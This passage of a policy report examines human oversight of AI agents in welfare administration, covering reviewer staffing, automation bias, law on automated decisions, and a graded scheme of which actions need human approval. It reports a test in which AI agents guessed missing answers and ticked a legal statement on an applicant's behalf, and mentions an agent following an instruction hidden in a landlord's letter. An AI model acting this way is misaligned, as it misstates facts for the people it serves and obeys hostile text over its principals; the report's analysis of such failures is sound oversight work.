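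Approving an agent's recommendation takes one click, but refusing it may mean reading the file, writing an explanation and missing a daily target. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's consent every time an officer overrides the agent, but not when the officer agrees. In SNAP, the state's error rate adds to the pressure to approve terminations, because it counts overpayments but not wrongful terminations.

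### How many cases an officer can review

Suppose an agency's AI agents propose 2,000 adverse actions a day, and it has 10 officers who can each spend six hours a day reviewing them. The officers would have 1.8 minutes per case, barely enough to read a summary. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews allowed five minutes to check a single discrepancy that AI had already flagged.

| Minutes per case | Officers needed for 2,000 cases a day | Cases 10 officers can review in a day |
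|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 28 | 720 |
| 10 | about 56 | 360 |
| 20 | about 111 | 180 |

Twenty minutes might be enough to open the pay stubs, compare them with the employer's records and read Rosa's letter. At that pace, the agency needs about 111 officers. If it keeps its 10, the backlog grows by 1,820 cases a day.

The extra officers may still be worth the money. Suppose 5% of the proposed actions are wrong, which makes 100 a day. If rushed officers caught errors as rarely as the testers in the coding study did, 86 households a day would wrongly lose money after a person had approved it. At $60 for an hour of an officer's time, reviewing all 2,000 cases properly would cost $40,000 a day. If the officers caught every error, that would be $400 for each household they protected, less than one month of Rosa's benefit. If only 1% of the actions were wrong, it would be $2,000.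 (The error rates and the hourly cost are invented.)

But the agency may not be able to find 100 more officers. Missouri's SNAP call centres, for example, had 200 to 300 staff for calls and interviews, according to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026). The state had estimated that it needed more than 400 just to answer most calls within two minutes, and it was already struggling to keep its staff. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, because applicants couldn't complete a required interview. A federal court ruled that these failures violated applicants' right to due process.

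Callers who gave up also made the wait longer for everyone, because they still needed food and phoned again. Daw and colleagues argue that the standard formula for staffing a call centre omits these repeat calls and so underestimates how many staff are needed. A backlog of reviews could grow in the same way, since a claimant who has heard nothing for three weeks will probably phone, write or apply again.

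The agency could instead send its officers fewer cases. If the agent investigated each discrepancy first and found an innocent explanation for 70% of them, 600 cases a day would remain. Reviewing those at 20 minutes each would take about 33 officers. But the agent would have removed the easy cases, so the rest might well take longer than 20 minutes.

### When claimants have agents too

Those 2,000 cases do not include the work that claimants' own software may create. A program can fill in forms or write appeals with very little effort from the claimant, but agency staff still have to deal with each one.

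#### TurboTax and food stamps

SNAP offices had a taste of this in 2015, with software much simpler than an AI agent. Intuit, the company behind the tax program TurboTax, had added a feature called Benefit Assist that used people's tax information to check whether they might qualify for SNAP. Intuit says it offered the feature to 30 million tax filers. Those who seemed eligible could apply through TurboTax, and Intuit sent the applications to the states by fax, according to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*

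Some states questioned whether the applications were valid. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP within USDA, told them in its *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) to process any application with a name, an address and a signature. The guidance also had to address applications that contained only symbols. The agency had learned of Benefit Assist only when states began asking about it, and it had no power to make Intuit stop.

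NCDHHS's *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter from North Carolina's health department to county offices, says that TurboTax appeared to be showing people the wrong benefit amount. Early reports suggested that some households already on SNAP were reapplying to get the amount TurboTax showed instead of the one their caseworker had calculated. Intuit stopped sending applications on 30 January, but by 6 February it was directing North Carolina users to the state's own website.

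#### Agents that fill in the form

For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP, tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on the online applications in California and Florida. Staff gave the agents an invented applicant's details and had them fill in the forms without submitting them. Both agents found the right website and began the application. Claude also noticed that the bank balance in a screenshot didn't match the figure on the form.

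The agents also made mistakes that could cause a real applicant to lose her benefit. The invented phone number had too many digits, and both agents entered only the first ten. If a caseworker called the wrong number for the interview, the agency might deny the claim on procedural grounds. The testers hadn't supplied a Social Security number, so ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked a box confirming that the user had read a legal statement. If Rosa's agent guessed like this, she might have to convince an investigator that the false answer wasn't hers.

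Propel calls this test exploratory, and neither agent completed the form within an hour without help. Better agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes. They will also be more pleasant to use, so more people will apply with them. The agency could then have more work than it can handle, even if the applications are better.

#### Signs of a flood

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, August 2026) collects 84 cases in which demand for a government service surged and a credible source attributed the surge to AI. The cases come from 11 countries, and nine concern benefits and social protection. In 58 of them, government officials made the link. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some of these submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

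In nearly all of these surges, people used chatbots to write text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own on a large scale. They don't claim to show how much of the extra demand AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Their method also favours cases where officials could recognise AI-written text, and an agent ticking boxes on a form looks the same as a person doing it.

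The extra replies could overwhelm a review office. Suppose 10% of the 2,000 people facing an adverse action currently reply in writing, and their own agents raise that to 60%. The office would receive 1,000 more replies a day and, at 10 minutes each, need about 28 more officers to read them. But some of those replies may include evidence, such as a pay stub, that the agency is about to make a mistake.

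Some of the added demand will also come from people who should already have been getting the money. Daw and colleagues point out that many people who miss an interview or make an error on a form do qualify. A claimant's agent could remind Rosa of her 10-day deadline, explain a confusing notice and help her find the right papers. If 1,000 eligible families apply because the form is easier, the office has more work, but the programme is reaching people it exists to help.

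Agencies can quickly discourage applications by closing online forms or requiring people to come in. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to reduce demand, but the obstacles most affect people who are poor or bad with computers. Adding staff or redesigning the service avoids this problem but takes longer. Propel proposes that agents label the applications they help with and that users check every answer that affects eligibility. That might spare caseworkers some bad guesses. Agencies shouldn't treat claimants with suspicion because of the label, though, or people will stop using it.

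### What makes a review effective

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) says that existing research doesn't settle which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices. It recommends giving reviewers enough time and support to overturn a decision, and then monitoring whether the process works. An agency therefore has to choose among measures backed by quite different amounts of evidence.

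#### Seeing the evidence before the recommendation

One of the most promising measures, which experiments have tested, is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green reports that this can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm's help. In Rosa's case, the software would first show the officer her pay stubs and her employer's records. The agent's figure would appear only after the officer had entered Rosa's August income. If the two figures differed, the software would block the action until somebody had found out why.

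This takes longer than reading a summary, and it doesn't suit every question. An officer can add up wages independently but may need the agent's help to notice a missing wage record. The automatic check for missing documents could therefore come first, without the agent's conclusion.

#### Written reasons

Allegheny County and some other agencies require staff to give written reasons when they override an algorithm. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons only for overrides could discourage officers from overriding, so they should have to give reasons for agreeing too.

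The officer's reason for approving should mention something in the evidence, such as the dates and amounts on two pay stubs. An officer could write "I agree with the assessment" without opening the file. The agent shouldn't draft the reason, or the officer will soon be approving both the assessment and the reason without reading them.

#### Planted test errors

An agency can measure how many errors its officers miss by adding cases with known errors to their queue. It might take a closed case, change the recommended result and block the software from acting on it. If 10 officers together review 180 cases a day and one in 100 is a test, the office will collect about 450 results in a year, enough to estimate the share of errors it catches to within about five percentage points.

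The coding study used planted errors to measure how often people missed a dangerous command. It didn't test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more alert, so using them as a remedy is still only a proposal. An officer can also catch every planted error by refusing everything, so a second officer should recheck some of the refusals. Managers should use the results mainly to find problems with the office, not to punish officers, since officers who fear punishment may look for the test cases instead of reading the others.

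#### Monitoring overrides and speed

The software can record how long an officer spends on each case and whether the officer opened the original documents. Forty approvals in 20 minutes would be a clear warning. The override rate, meaning the share of the agent's recommendations that officers reject, is less informative, but a sudden fall might mean that a new manager is discouraging rejections or that a new version of the agent writes more persuasive summaries. These measures are reasons to look more closely, but they make poor targets, because an officer who has to reject 5% of recommendations will reject 5% whether or not those recommendations are wrong.

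Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want continuing training, but say it isn't yet clear what that training should contain. Training alone won't be enough, because in the studies Green cites, automation bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

#### Limiting the number of cases

The agency could also limit adverse actions to the number its officers can properly review. With 10 officers and 20 minutes per case, the software would release 180 proposals a day, and payments would continue in the other cases until an officer was free. This limit shouldn't apply to new applications, because those applicants would get no payments while they waited.

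Nobody seems to have tested such a cap in a benefits office, though the testers caught a smaller share of errors after 50 requests, which gives the cap some indirect support. Managers under pressure could get around the cap by declaring that a review now takes five minutes, so the agency should set the review time by watching careful officers work, and publish it.

#### Testing the whole system first

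Even a careful officer will approve a wrong decision if the agency's own rules are wrong, as Robodebt's were. Green therefore wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before using it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts give more weight to an agency's decisions if it has properly audited its AI systems. These are proposals too, and audits need expert staff. The US government was cutting such staff while federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

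Before giving an agent any power over payments, a benefits agency could start with a much smaller test. It could choose 500 closed cases with known answers, put mistakes into 100 of the agent's recommendations, and have officers review all 500 under normal working conditions. If the officers approved 80 of the mistakes, the agency would know that their review missed most errors, and no family would have lost benefits in the test.

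## What the law already reserves for a person

Several countries' laws already limit what a benefits agency can leave to software, though most were written before AI agents existed. Some give claimants a hearing before their payments stop or require a public employee to make the decision. Others let claimants ask for a person to intervene after a decision, or restrict full automation where officials have discretion.

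### A hearing before payments stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled for New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or planned to stop. The city had let people object in writing beforehand, but they could get a hearing in person only after the money had stopped. The Court said the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who was cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. The city also had to give its reasons and let people speak, present evidence and question witnesses against them.

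Under *Goldberg*, the decision-maker must be impartial and can't have taken part in the decision under review. The Court had no reason in 1970 to say that the decision-maker must be human. But a second copy of the agent that proposed ending Rosa's benefit would be a poor choice, since it might well repeat the first one's mistake.

*Goldberg* doesn't require a person to check a termination before the notice goes out. If Rosa never asks for a hearing, her benefit can end without anyone looking at her file.

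Six years later, the Court allowed the government to stop some benefits before a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire. The Court said a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because these benefits didn't depend on being poor and partly because officials could judge most medical evidence on paper. It weighed three factors that American courts still use:

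- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the extra safeguard would cost the government, including the burden on its staff

Texas uses a bot to compare SNAP records with death records and find perfect matches, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies. If someone who lives alone appears to have died, the bot updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action.

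A living person whom the records list as dead could lose all their food money, so the first factor favours more protection. The second factor mostly favours the bot, because requiring a perfect match makes it unlikely to confuse two people. The bot can't detect a death recorded by mistake, but the notice gives a living recipient the chance to phone and say they are alive.

On the third factor, suppose, using invented figures, that the bot flags 10,000 people a year, 20 of whom are alive, and that a six-minute call to each household costs $6. The calls would cost $60,000, or $3,000 for each living person flagged, and some of those 20 would have responded to the notice anyway. A court would probably let Texas keep the bot without requiring the calls.

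The result could be different for an agent that ends benefits because someone's wages look too high. In the earlier staffing example, where 5% of proposals were wrong, careful review cost about $400 for each family it protected, much less than Rosa would go without during a three-month mistake. That strongly supports having a person review the case before the notice goes out, although courts don't weigh the costs this precisely.

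*Mathews* has two weaknesses as a protection against faulty software. Courts applying it weigh the risk of error across cases generally, so a system that is accurate overall but always wrong about a small group might pass. Claimants also need to know how often the software makes mistakes, which Michigan hasn't disclosed for its SNAP assistant.

### A public employee who makes the decision

SNAP has a stricter rule about who decides. Federal law requires states to use merit-system employees, meaning public staff hired under civil service standards, for certification. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service says certification includes interviewing applicants, deciding eligibility and benefit amounts, and making changes that could affect either. It adds that using other staff, such as private contractors, led to systemic failures in some states.

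The 2025 automation memo applies this rule to software. States must notify the agency when they introduce bots that follow fixed rules, and the memo lists examples the agency has accepted. In Illinois, a bot processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed and sends any other report to a worker. In Georgia, a bot prepares some renewals, but a worker must certify them. A Texas bot is the only one listed that starts an adverse action by itself.

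A state needs approval before using AI. It must explain how the system would affect privacy, access to benefits and the work of merit staff. It must also explain how it would limit bias, monitor accuracy and reconstruct individual actions when someone appeals.

The approval requirement also covers software that flags cases for extra checks, which seems to describe Michigan's assistant. In August 2026, Michigan Public reported that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan wanted to know whether the state had obtained federal approval and whether the tool made more mistakes with complicated applications or those from people writing in a second language.

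The memo was still in use in 2026. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Process and Technology Improvement Grants (PTIGs)* (2026), a call for applications published in May, limits funding for advanced automation to the kinds that require only notification under the memo. Confusingly, the same call suggests tools that flag cases likely to contain payment errors.

The merit-staff rule is under review. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) says the agency is working out what this means for SNAP and, in the meantime, is inviting states to propose trials in which non-merit staff certify claims.

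This matters for AI because, according to APHSA's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), earlier guidance counted bots as non-merit staff, which barred them from certifying claims. If contractors could certify claims, that argument against letting software certify them would be weaker. But the invitation refers to "personnel", and a state would still need approval to use AI. APHSA says such trials can last up to five years and affect up to 15% of the population.

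#### Treating the computer's decision as an official's

Britain and Australia took nearly the opposite approach. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department head use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as if the department head had made it. LSJ describes a similar provision in migration law, dating from 2001.

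The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) explains how Australia now drafts such provisions. A computer needs express authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation, and the law must name a position, usually a minister or agency head, whose holder is ultimately responsible.

This gives claimants someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't mean that anyone read their files. It also couldn't have made Robodebt's averaging lawful.

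### A person to ask afterwards

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has such an effect. But a country can pass a law allowing these decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. For a benefits agency, Article 22 is therefore mainly a requirement to get legal authority and protect claimants when it automates such decisions.

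Britain inherited the article and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as the health data involved in many disability claims. The change matters more to lenders and employers than to DWP, since British law already let computers make benefit decisions.

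The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, another British law of 2025, lets DWP order banks to deduct benefit debts from the accounts of people who no longer receive benefits and whose wages it can't easily collect from. DWP must first examine their bank statements and give them a chance to object. Ministers told Parliament that staff, not software, would make these decisions. Checking someone's bank balance can prevent hardship, but it won't reveal an error in the debt itself.

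The right to a later review helps only people who use it. Carney notes that about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached a tribunal. In around 210 of those cases, the tribunal found the method unlawful, and the government did not appeal any of them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling against the whole scheme.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the agency whether or not anyone complains. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper about software for allocating humanitarian aid, quotes the relevant category, which covers AI that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". The category also covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

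Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight of these systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output, stop it and watch for automation bias. The agency must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act comes closer than most laws to describing a useful reviewer, but it doesn't specify how long a review should take or what share of errors reviewers must catch.

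None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a claimant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI". Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They can waive the requirements but must publicly disclose any waiver. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy, so the basic idea has survived a change of government.

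The memo covers the Social Security Administration, a federal agency, but doesn't directly cover the state agencies that decide most SNAP and Medicaid claims.

### Decisions that require discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only if another law permits them and the official has no discretion or room for judgement. Under this rule, a computer could calculate a fee but couldn't decide whether to waive it for hardship.

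A separate rule for German social benefits, in Book X of the Social Code, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Discretion would often be such a reason, though the provision doesn't mention it. The rule also requires the agency to consider relevant facts that a claimant provides and the automated process would miss. If Rosa lived in Germany and wrote that her August pay included money for July, the agency couldn't ignore this just because its form had no box for back pay.

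In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to get legal advice before asking for a law that would automate discretion. Its examples of discretion include deciding whether to start an investigation and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. Parliamentary committees also check whether a proposed law would replace individual judgement with fixed criteria. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations after 2022 show what can happen when the law gives officials discretion that the software leaves out.

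Parliament can still authorise such automation. In July 2026, iTnews reported on a disability insurance bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find automated decisions harder to challenge. Three years earlier, minister Bill Shorten had rejected comparisons with Robodebt by pointing out that the disability agency's assessments kept a human involved, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

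A general law might settle which judgements agencies can automate. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Kate Chaney's bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and let people override the software. But her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework. The attorney-general's department was still consulting on that framework in September.

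### When advice counts as a decision

Many of these rules apply only to decisions, so an agency may avoid them by saying that its software merely gives advice. The EU's highest court limited this defence in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

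The same reasoning could apply if an agent recommends ending Rosa's benefit and the officer who reviews its recommendations almost always agrees. But the court didn't set an approval rate above which advice counts as a decision, and a high rate alone wouldn't show that the agent is in effect deciding, since its recommendations may usually be right. Testing whether the officer catches deliberately planted errors would give better evidence.

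The test in American federal policy is whether the software's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. A framework for nutrition programmes from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2024) was clearer, because it put a tool that recommends an eligibility decision in the same high-risk group as one that makes the decision. But the framework implemented an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so states can't rely on it as a guide to current policy.

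Australian review law generally recognises a decision much later, at the final outcome, which leaves out many steps that can determine it. Carney gives the example of the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, an algorithm that assigns unemployed people to different levels of support. It affects what they must do to keep their payments, but they can't ask a tribunal to review the classification. Under Robodebt, the department also delayed or refused to make the formal decision that would have let people appeal.

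Carney would let people challenge that kind of classification but not their selection for a fraud check, arguing that an algorithm that picks cases does no more harm than an investigator who picks them. This is reasonable if payments continue during the check, but much less convincing for the British claimants who went without money for months after software flagged them.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require more openness about automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). The duty covers programs that substantially help a person decide as well as programs that decide alone. But an agency can comply by putting a general description in its privacy policy, and Rosa couldn't learn from that whether software influenced her case. Agencies have a poor record even on general disclosure. The information commissioner's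 office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reported.

### Whether a signature is enough

Suppose an agent decides that Rosa no longer qualifies and a merit-system employee clicks "approve" after ten seconds. SNAP's rule requires the employee to determine eligibility, but the automation memo doesn't specify how much of the reasoning must be the employee's own, so a state could argue that the click was enough. That argument would be weak, because the rule would then require little more than that the person clicking be a merit-system employee.

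Data protection law goes further. Under EU regulators' guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test in Britain's 2025 Act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define in more detail. They could require the officer to read the evidence, or accept a glance at the agent's summary as enough.

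Neither standard is easy for a claimant to enforce. Rosa sees an officer's name on her letter, but she can't see that the officer spent ten seconds on her file. She would need the software's log to prove that nobody opened her pay stubs. Courts could make this easier by requiring the agency to produce the log and prove that a real review took place.

### Rules written for fixed software

Some laws treat a computer's decision as an official's, on the assumption that the official controls the computer. Australia's section 6A refers to programs used "under the Secretary's control", and the British law requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. This wording suits software that does the same thing every time, but if an agent follows an instruction hidden in a landlord's letter, it is debatable whether the department controlled it. Courts should be slow to accept a department's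 argument that it lacked control, because it chose to let the agent read letters and change records.

The opposite problem arose in an Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). An official used software to generate a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle a debt without further interest. The tax office later asked for the interest, and a court found that the office had never made a decision to waive it, because no person had gone through the mental process of deciding. On that reasoning, if an agent wrote to tell Rosa she didn't have to repay $80, the agency might be able to disown the letter. Section 6A could prevent this in Australian social security, but only if the letter counts as a decision made under an arrangement the department has authorised.

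Approval rules are also hard to apply to agents, because a supplier can replace the language model without changing anything a caseworker sees. SNAP's memo requires a state to monitor accuracy over time but doesn't specify whether a new model needs new approval. If new approval isn't required, claimants might face a different system a month after federal officials approved the original.

Some newer rules would not cover the older kind of software that caused the best-known disasters. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and so did USDA's 2024 framework. Probably neither would have covered Robodebt's averaging. An agency could also have an AI agent gather the facts and conventional code end the benefit. Rosa would lose the same $520 a month either way, so a rule based on the action would protect her better than one based on which part of the software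 carried it out.

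## Which actions need a person's approval: a graded scheme

A rule based on actions must list those actions and justify how it treats each one. Governments and researchers have published several schemes for grading AI systems, but most were written for other purposes and fit welfare badly.

### What existing schemes would allow

The US health department's plan for state and local agencies (HHS, 2024) sorts uses of AI in benefits into three groups by risk. The riskiest group includes software that decides eligibility, and software that only recommends a decision to a caseworker. It also includes using AI to renew benefits, send notices and end payments. The middle group is mostly chatbots that answer questions from staff or the public. The third group includes reading scanned forms, drafting documents and summarising case files, which HHS thinks are unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

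HHS was right to treat a recommendation like a decision, since a busy officer may accept whatever the software proposes. But its plan puts both renewing and ending Rosa's benefit in the top group, so it doesn't help a state decide which can go ahead without an officer. The plan also seems to have rules that are too loose for summaries, which can hide the fact that the agent skipped a step.

The plan was never mandatory. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. HHS doesn't seem to have withdrawn the plan itself, but its later AI strategy mainly covers internal operations and federal use, the American Hospital Association reports.

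*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents on five levels by how much the user still does. At the lowest level, the user runs the work and the agent helps on request. As the agent's independence grows, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. The designer chooses the level, so an agency can give a capable agent very little independence.

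However, Rosa isn't the user. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the request, which in a benefits office would be a caseworker or even another AI agent. If one agent stopped her payments after another agent approved, the system would still have an "approver". A single level for the whole agent is also too coarse. The same agent might reasonably search wage records unsupervised but have no role in deciding whether Rosa committed fraud.

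Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over control. They would rule out agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A benefits agency doesn't need such an agent, so the ban would hardly restrict it. But the ban wouldn't cover an agent that had one fixed tool for ending benefits and used it 10,000 times. Robodebt would have ranked very low on their scale of autonomy, because it involved no AI model.

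Recent government guidance focuses more on individual actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of claimants' files. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for a person to confirm any action that changes a system, such as approving, spending or updating a record, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* would allow much more, because it accepts oversight by a person who watches the agent and can step in.

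The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments. It describes how the company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. Dayos's agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. An engineer approves the agent's fixes for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

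If Dayos's agent leaves a risky request alone, the request usually just waits for an engineer. In a benefits office, the delay itself can harm claimants. If the Canadian rule had covered Medicaid renewals after the pandemic, officials would have had to confirm roughly 34 million renewals that software completed from existing data, and some people might have lost coverage while they waited. None of these schemes treats giving a claimant money differently from taking it away.

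### Six questions about an action

A scheme for welfare should first separate adverse actions from others. A person should approve adverse actions before they take effect, because a wrongful termination can leave a family without food, while a wrongful approval usually costs the state some money.

The agency should also ask whether it can undo a mistake before the mistake does harm. If it wrongly ends Rosa's benefit but restores it before her next payment is due, she loses nothing. A change of address is easy to reverse too, but only until somebody else receives her replacement card.

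Some actions require discretion or a judgement about a person's intent, such as whether Rosa hid her wages on purpose. For these actions, the agent should gather evidence without recommending an answer, because a risk score or a label such as "fraud" can change how people read the file.

If untrusted text could have influenced an action, the action needs stricter treatment unless an independent record confirms the information in the text. An agent could rely on a pay stub that matches the state's wage records, but a person should check a figure that appears only in an uploaded letter.

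It also matters whether the claimant can contest the action. Rosa can appeal a termination, but she may never learn that software chose her for a fraud check. Mistakes in choosing whom to check won't show up in appeals, so the agency has to look for them itself.

Finally, one error might repeat across many cases. Approving cases individually would have done little to prevent this under Robodebt. Even where no officer approves each case, someone independent should approve the method before the agency uses it, and the software should limit how many actions an agent can take in a day.

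The answers sort actions into four tiers:

- **Act alone:** the agent completes the action, and the agency keeps a log.
- **Act and sample:** the agent completes the action, officers check a random sample, and the agency can easily reverse mistakes.
- **Person approves:** the agent prepares the action, but it takes effect only after a named person has seen the evidence and agreed.
- **Person decides:** the agent assembles evidence and makes no recommendation.

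### When a check beforehand is worth its cost

Prior review has a cost, and it can also delay help. It is worthwhile when:

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × harm per error > cost of review + harm from delay

The figures below are invented. The $15 would pay for 15 minutes of an officer's time at $60 an hour.

| Per case | Ending a benefit | Approving a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without review | 4% | 4% |
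| Error rate with review | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from one error | $3,000 | $300 |
| Harm that review prevents | $60 | $6 |
| Cost of review | $15 | $15 |
| Harm from delay | $0 | $40 |
| Review first? | Yes | No |

Even a perfect reviewer of approvals would prevent only $12 of harm per case, which is less than the review costs before counting any delay. Reviewing terminations would be worth the cost if it lowered the error rate by just over half a percentage point.

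The $0 for delay assumes that payments continue during the review and that the officer finishes before the next payday. If the officer finishes late, the state may pay another $520, in most cases to a household that no longer qualifies. If the full $520 counted as a loss, it would outweigh the $60. But the household receives that money, so it isn't the same kind of loss as a family going hungry. The better remedy is to hire enough officers to finish on time.

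The test also can't sensibly price every harm. Somebody who loses health cover may miss treatment, and a false accusation of fraud can do damage that a refund can't repair. An agency should require review in such cases regardless of the formula's result. It should also plant known errors in officers' queues to measure the error rate with review, because an optimistic guess at that rate could justify almost any approval step.

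Correlated errors cause a different problem. Suppose the entire 4% error rate comes from one mistaken rule about back pay, and officers follow the same rule. Review would not lower the error rate, so its value under the formula would be zero. The agency would need to correct the rule instead. Thousands of identical errors can also overwhelm the appeals office, which makes each error last longer and cost more than $3,000.

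### The scheme

The table sets minimum safeguards, and an agency must still follow any law that requires more.

| Action | Tier | Main reason | What the software permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search records for missing wages or a new address | Act alone | Changes nothing in the case | Read-only access to the open case |
| Remind a claimant of a deadline | Act alone | Missing a deadline can end a benefit | Fixed wording, with dates from the case record |
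| Put an application on the seven-day track | Act alone | A missed case may wait three weeks longer | Agent can add the marker but not remove it |
| Ask a claimant for documents | Act and sample | An unanswered request can lead to a denial | Fixed list of documents, no power to deny |
| Renew a benefit at the same amount or more | Act and sample | Delay can cut off people who qualify | Works only if independent records confirm the facts |
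| Approve a new claim in full | Act and sample | Delay often costs more than an error | Same check of records, and ordinary code sets the amount |
| Close a discrepancy in the claimant's favour | Act and sample | Spares honest people an inquiry | Agent must attach a dated, independent record |
| Change a payment account or address | Person approves (the claimant) | One change can divert a whole benefit | Old details stay in use until the claimant confirms |
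| Pay more than $1,000 in arrears | Person approves (two officers) | No earlier payment to compare it with | Agent can prepare the payment but not release it |
| Refuse, cut, suspend or end a benefit under a fixed rule | Person approves | The loss often comes before an appeal | Agent can draft a notice but not send it |
| Raise a debt | Person approves | Mismatched records don't prove a debt | Blocked unless every pay period has a dated amount |
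| Open a fraud investigation | Person decides | Needs judgement and is hard to contest | Agent can attach records but not change the case's status |
| Judge intent, an excuse or who is in the household | Person decides | Needs discretion or weighing of accounts | No field for a recommendation |
| Sign or submit a form with the claimant's own agent | Person approves (the claimant) | Agents have guessed answers and ticked legal statements | Separate signing step that displays the key answers |

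If a claimant doesn't answer a request for documents, the software should pass the case to a worker instead of denying the claim.

When someone asks to have benefits paid into a new bank account, confirming the change with the claimant, using contact details the agency already had, is a better safeguard than an officer's approval. Staff at the Social Security Administration often failed to verify callers' identities.

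The last row covers software the agency doesn't control. If Rosa's own agent fills in her application, she should see the answers that affect eligibility and sign the form herself. But the agency shouldn't reject an application because an agent submitted it. It can count the application from the day it arrived and ask Rosa to confirm the answers at her interview, so that she doesn't lose days of benefits. People who can't use the signing page need another way to confirm their answers.

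#### Enforcing the permissions

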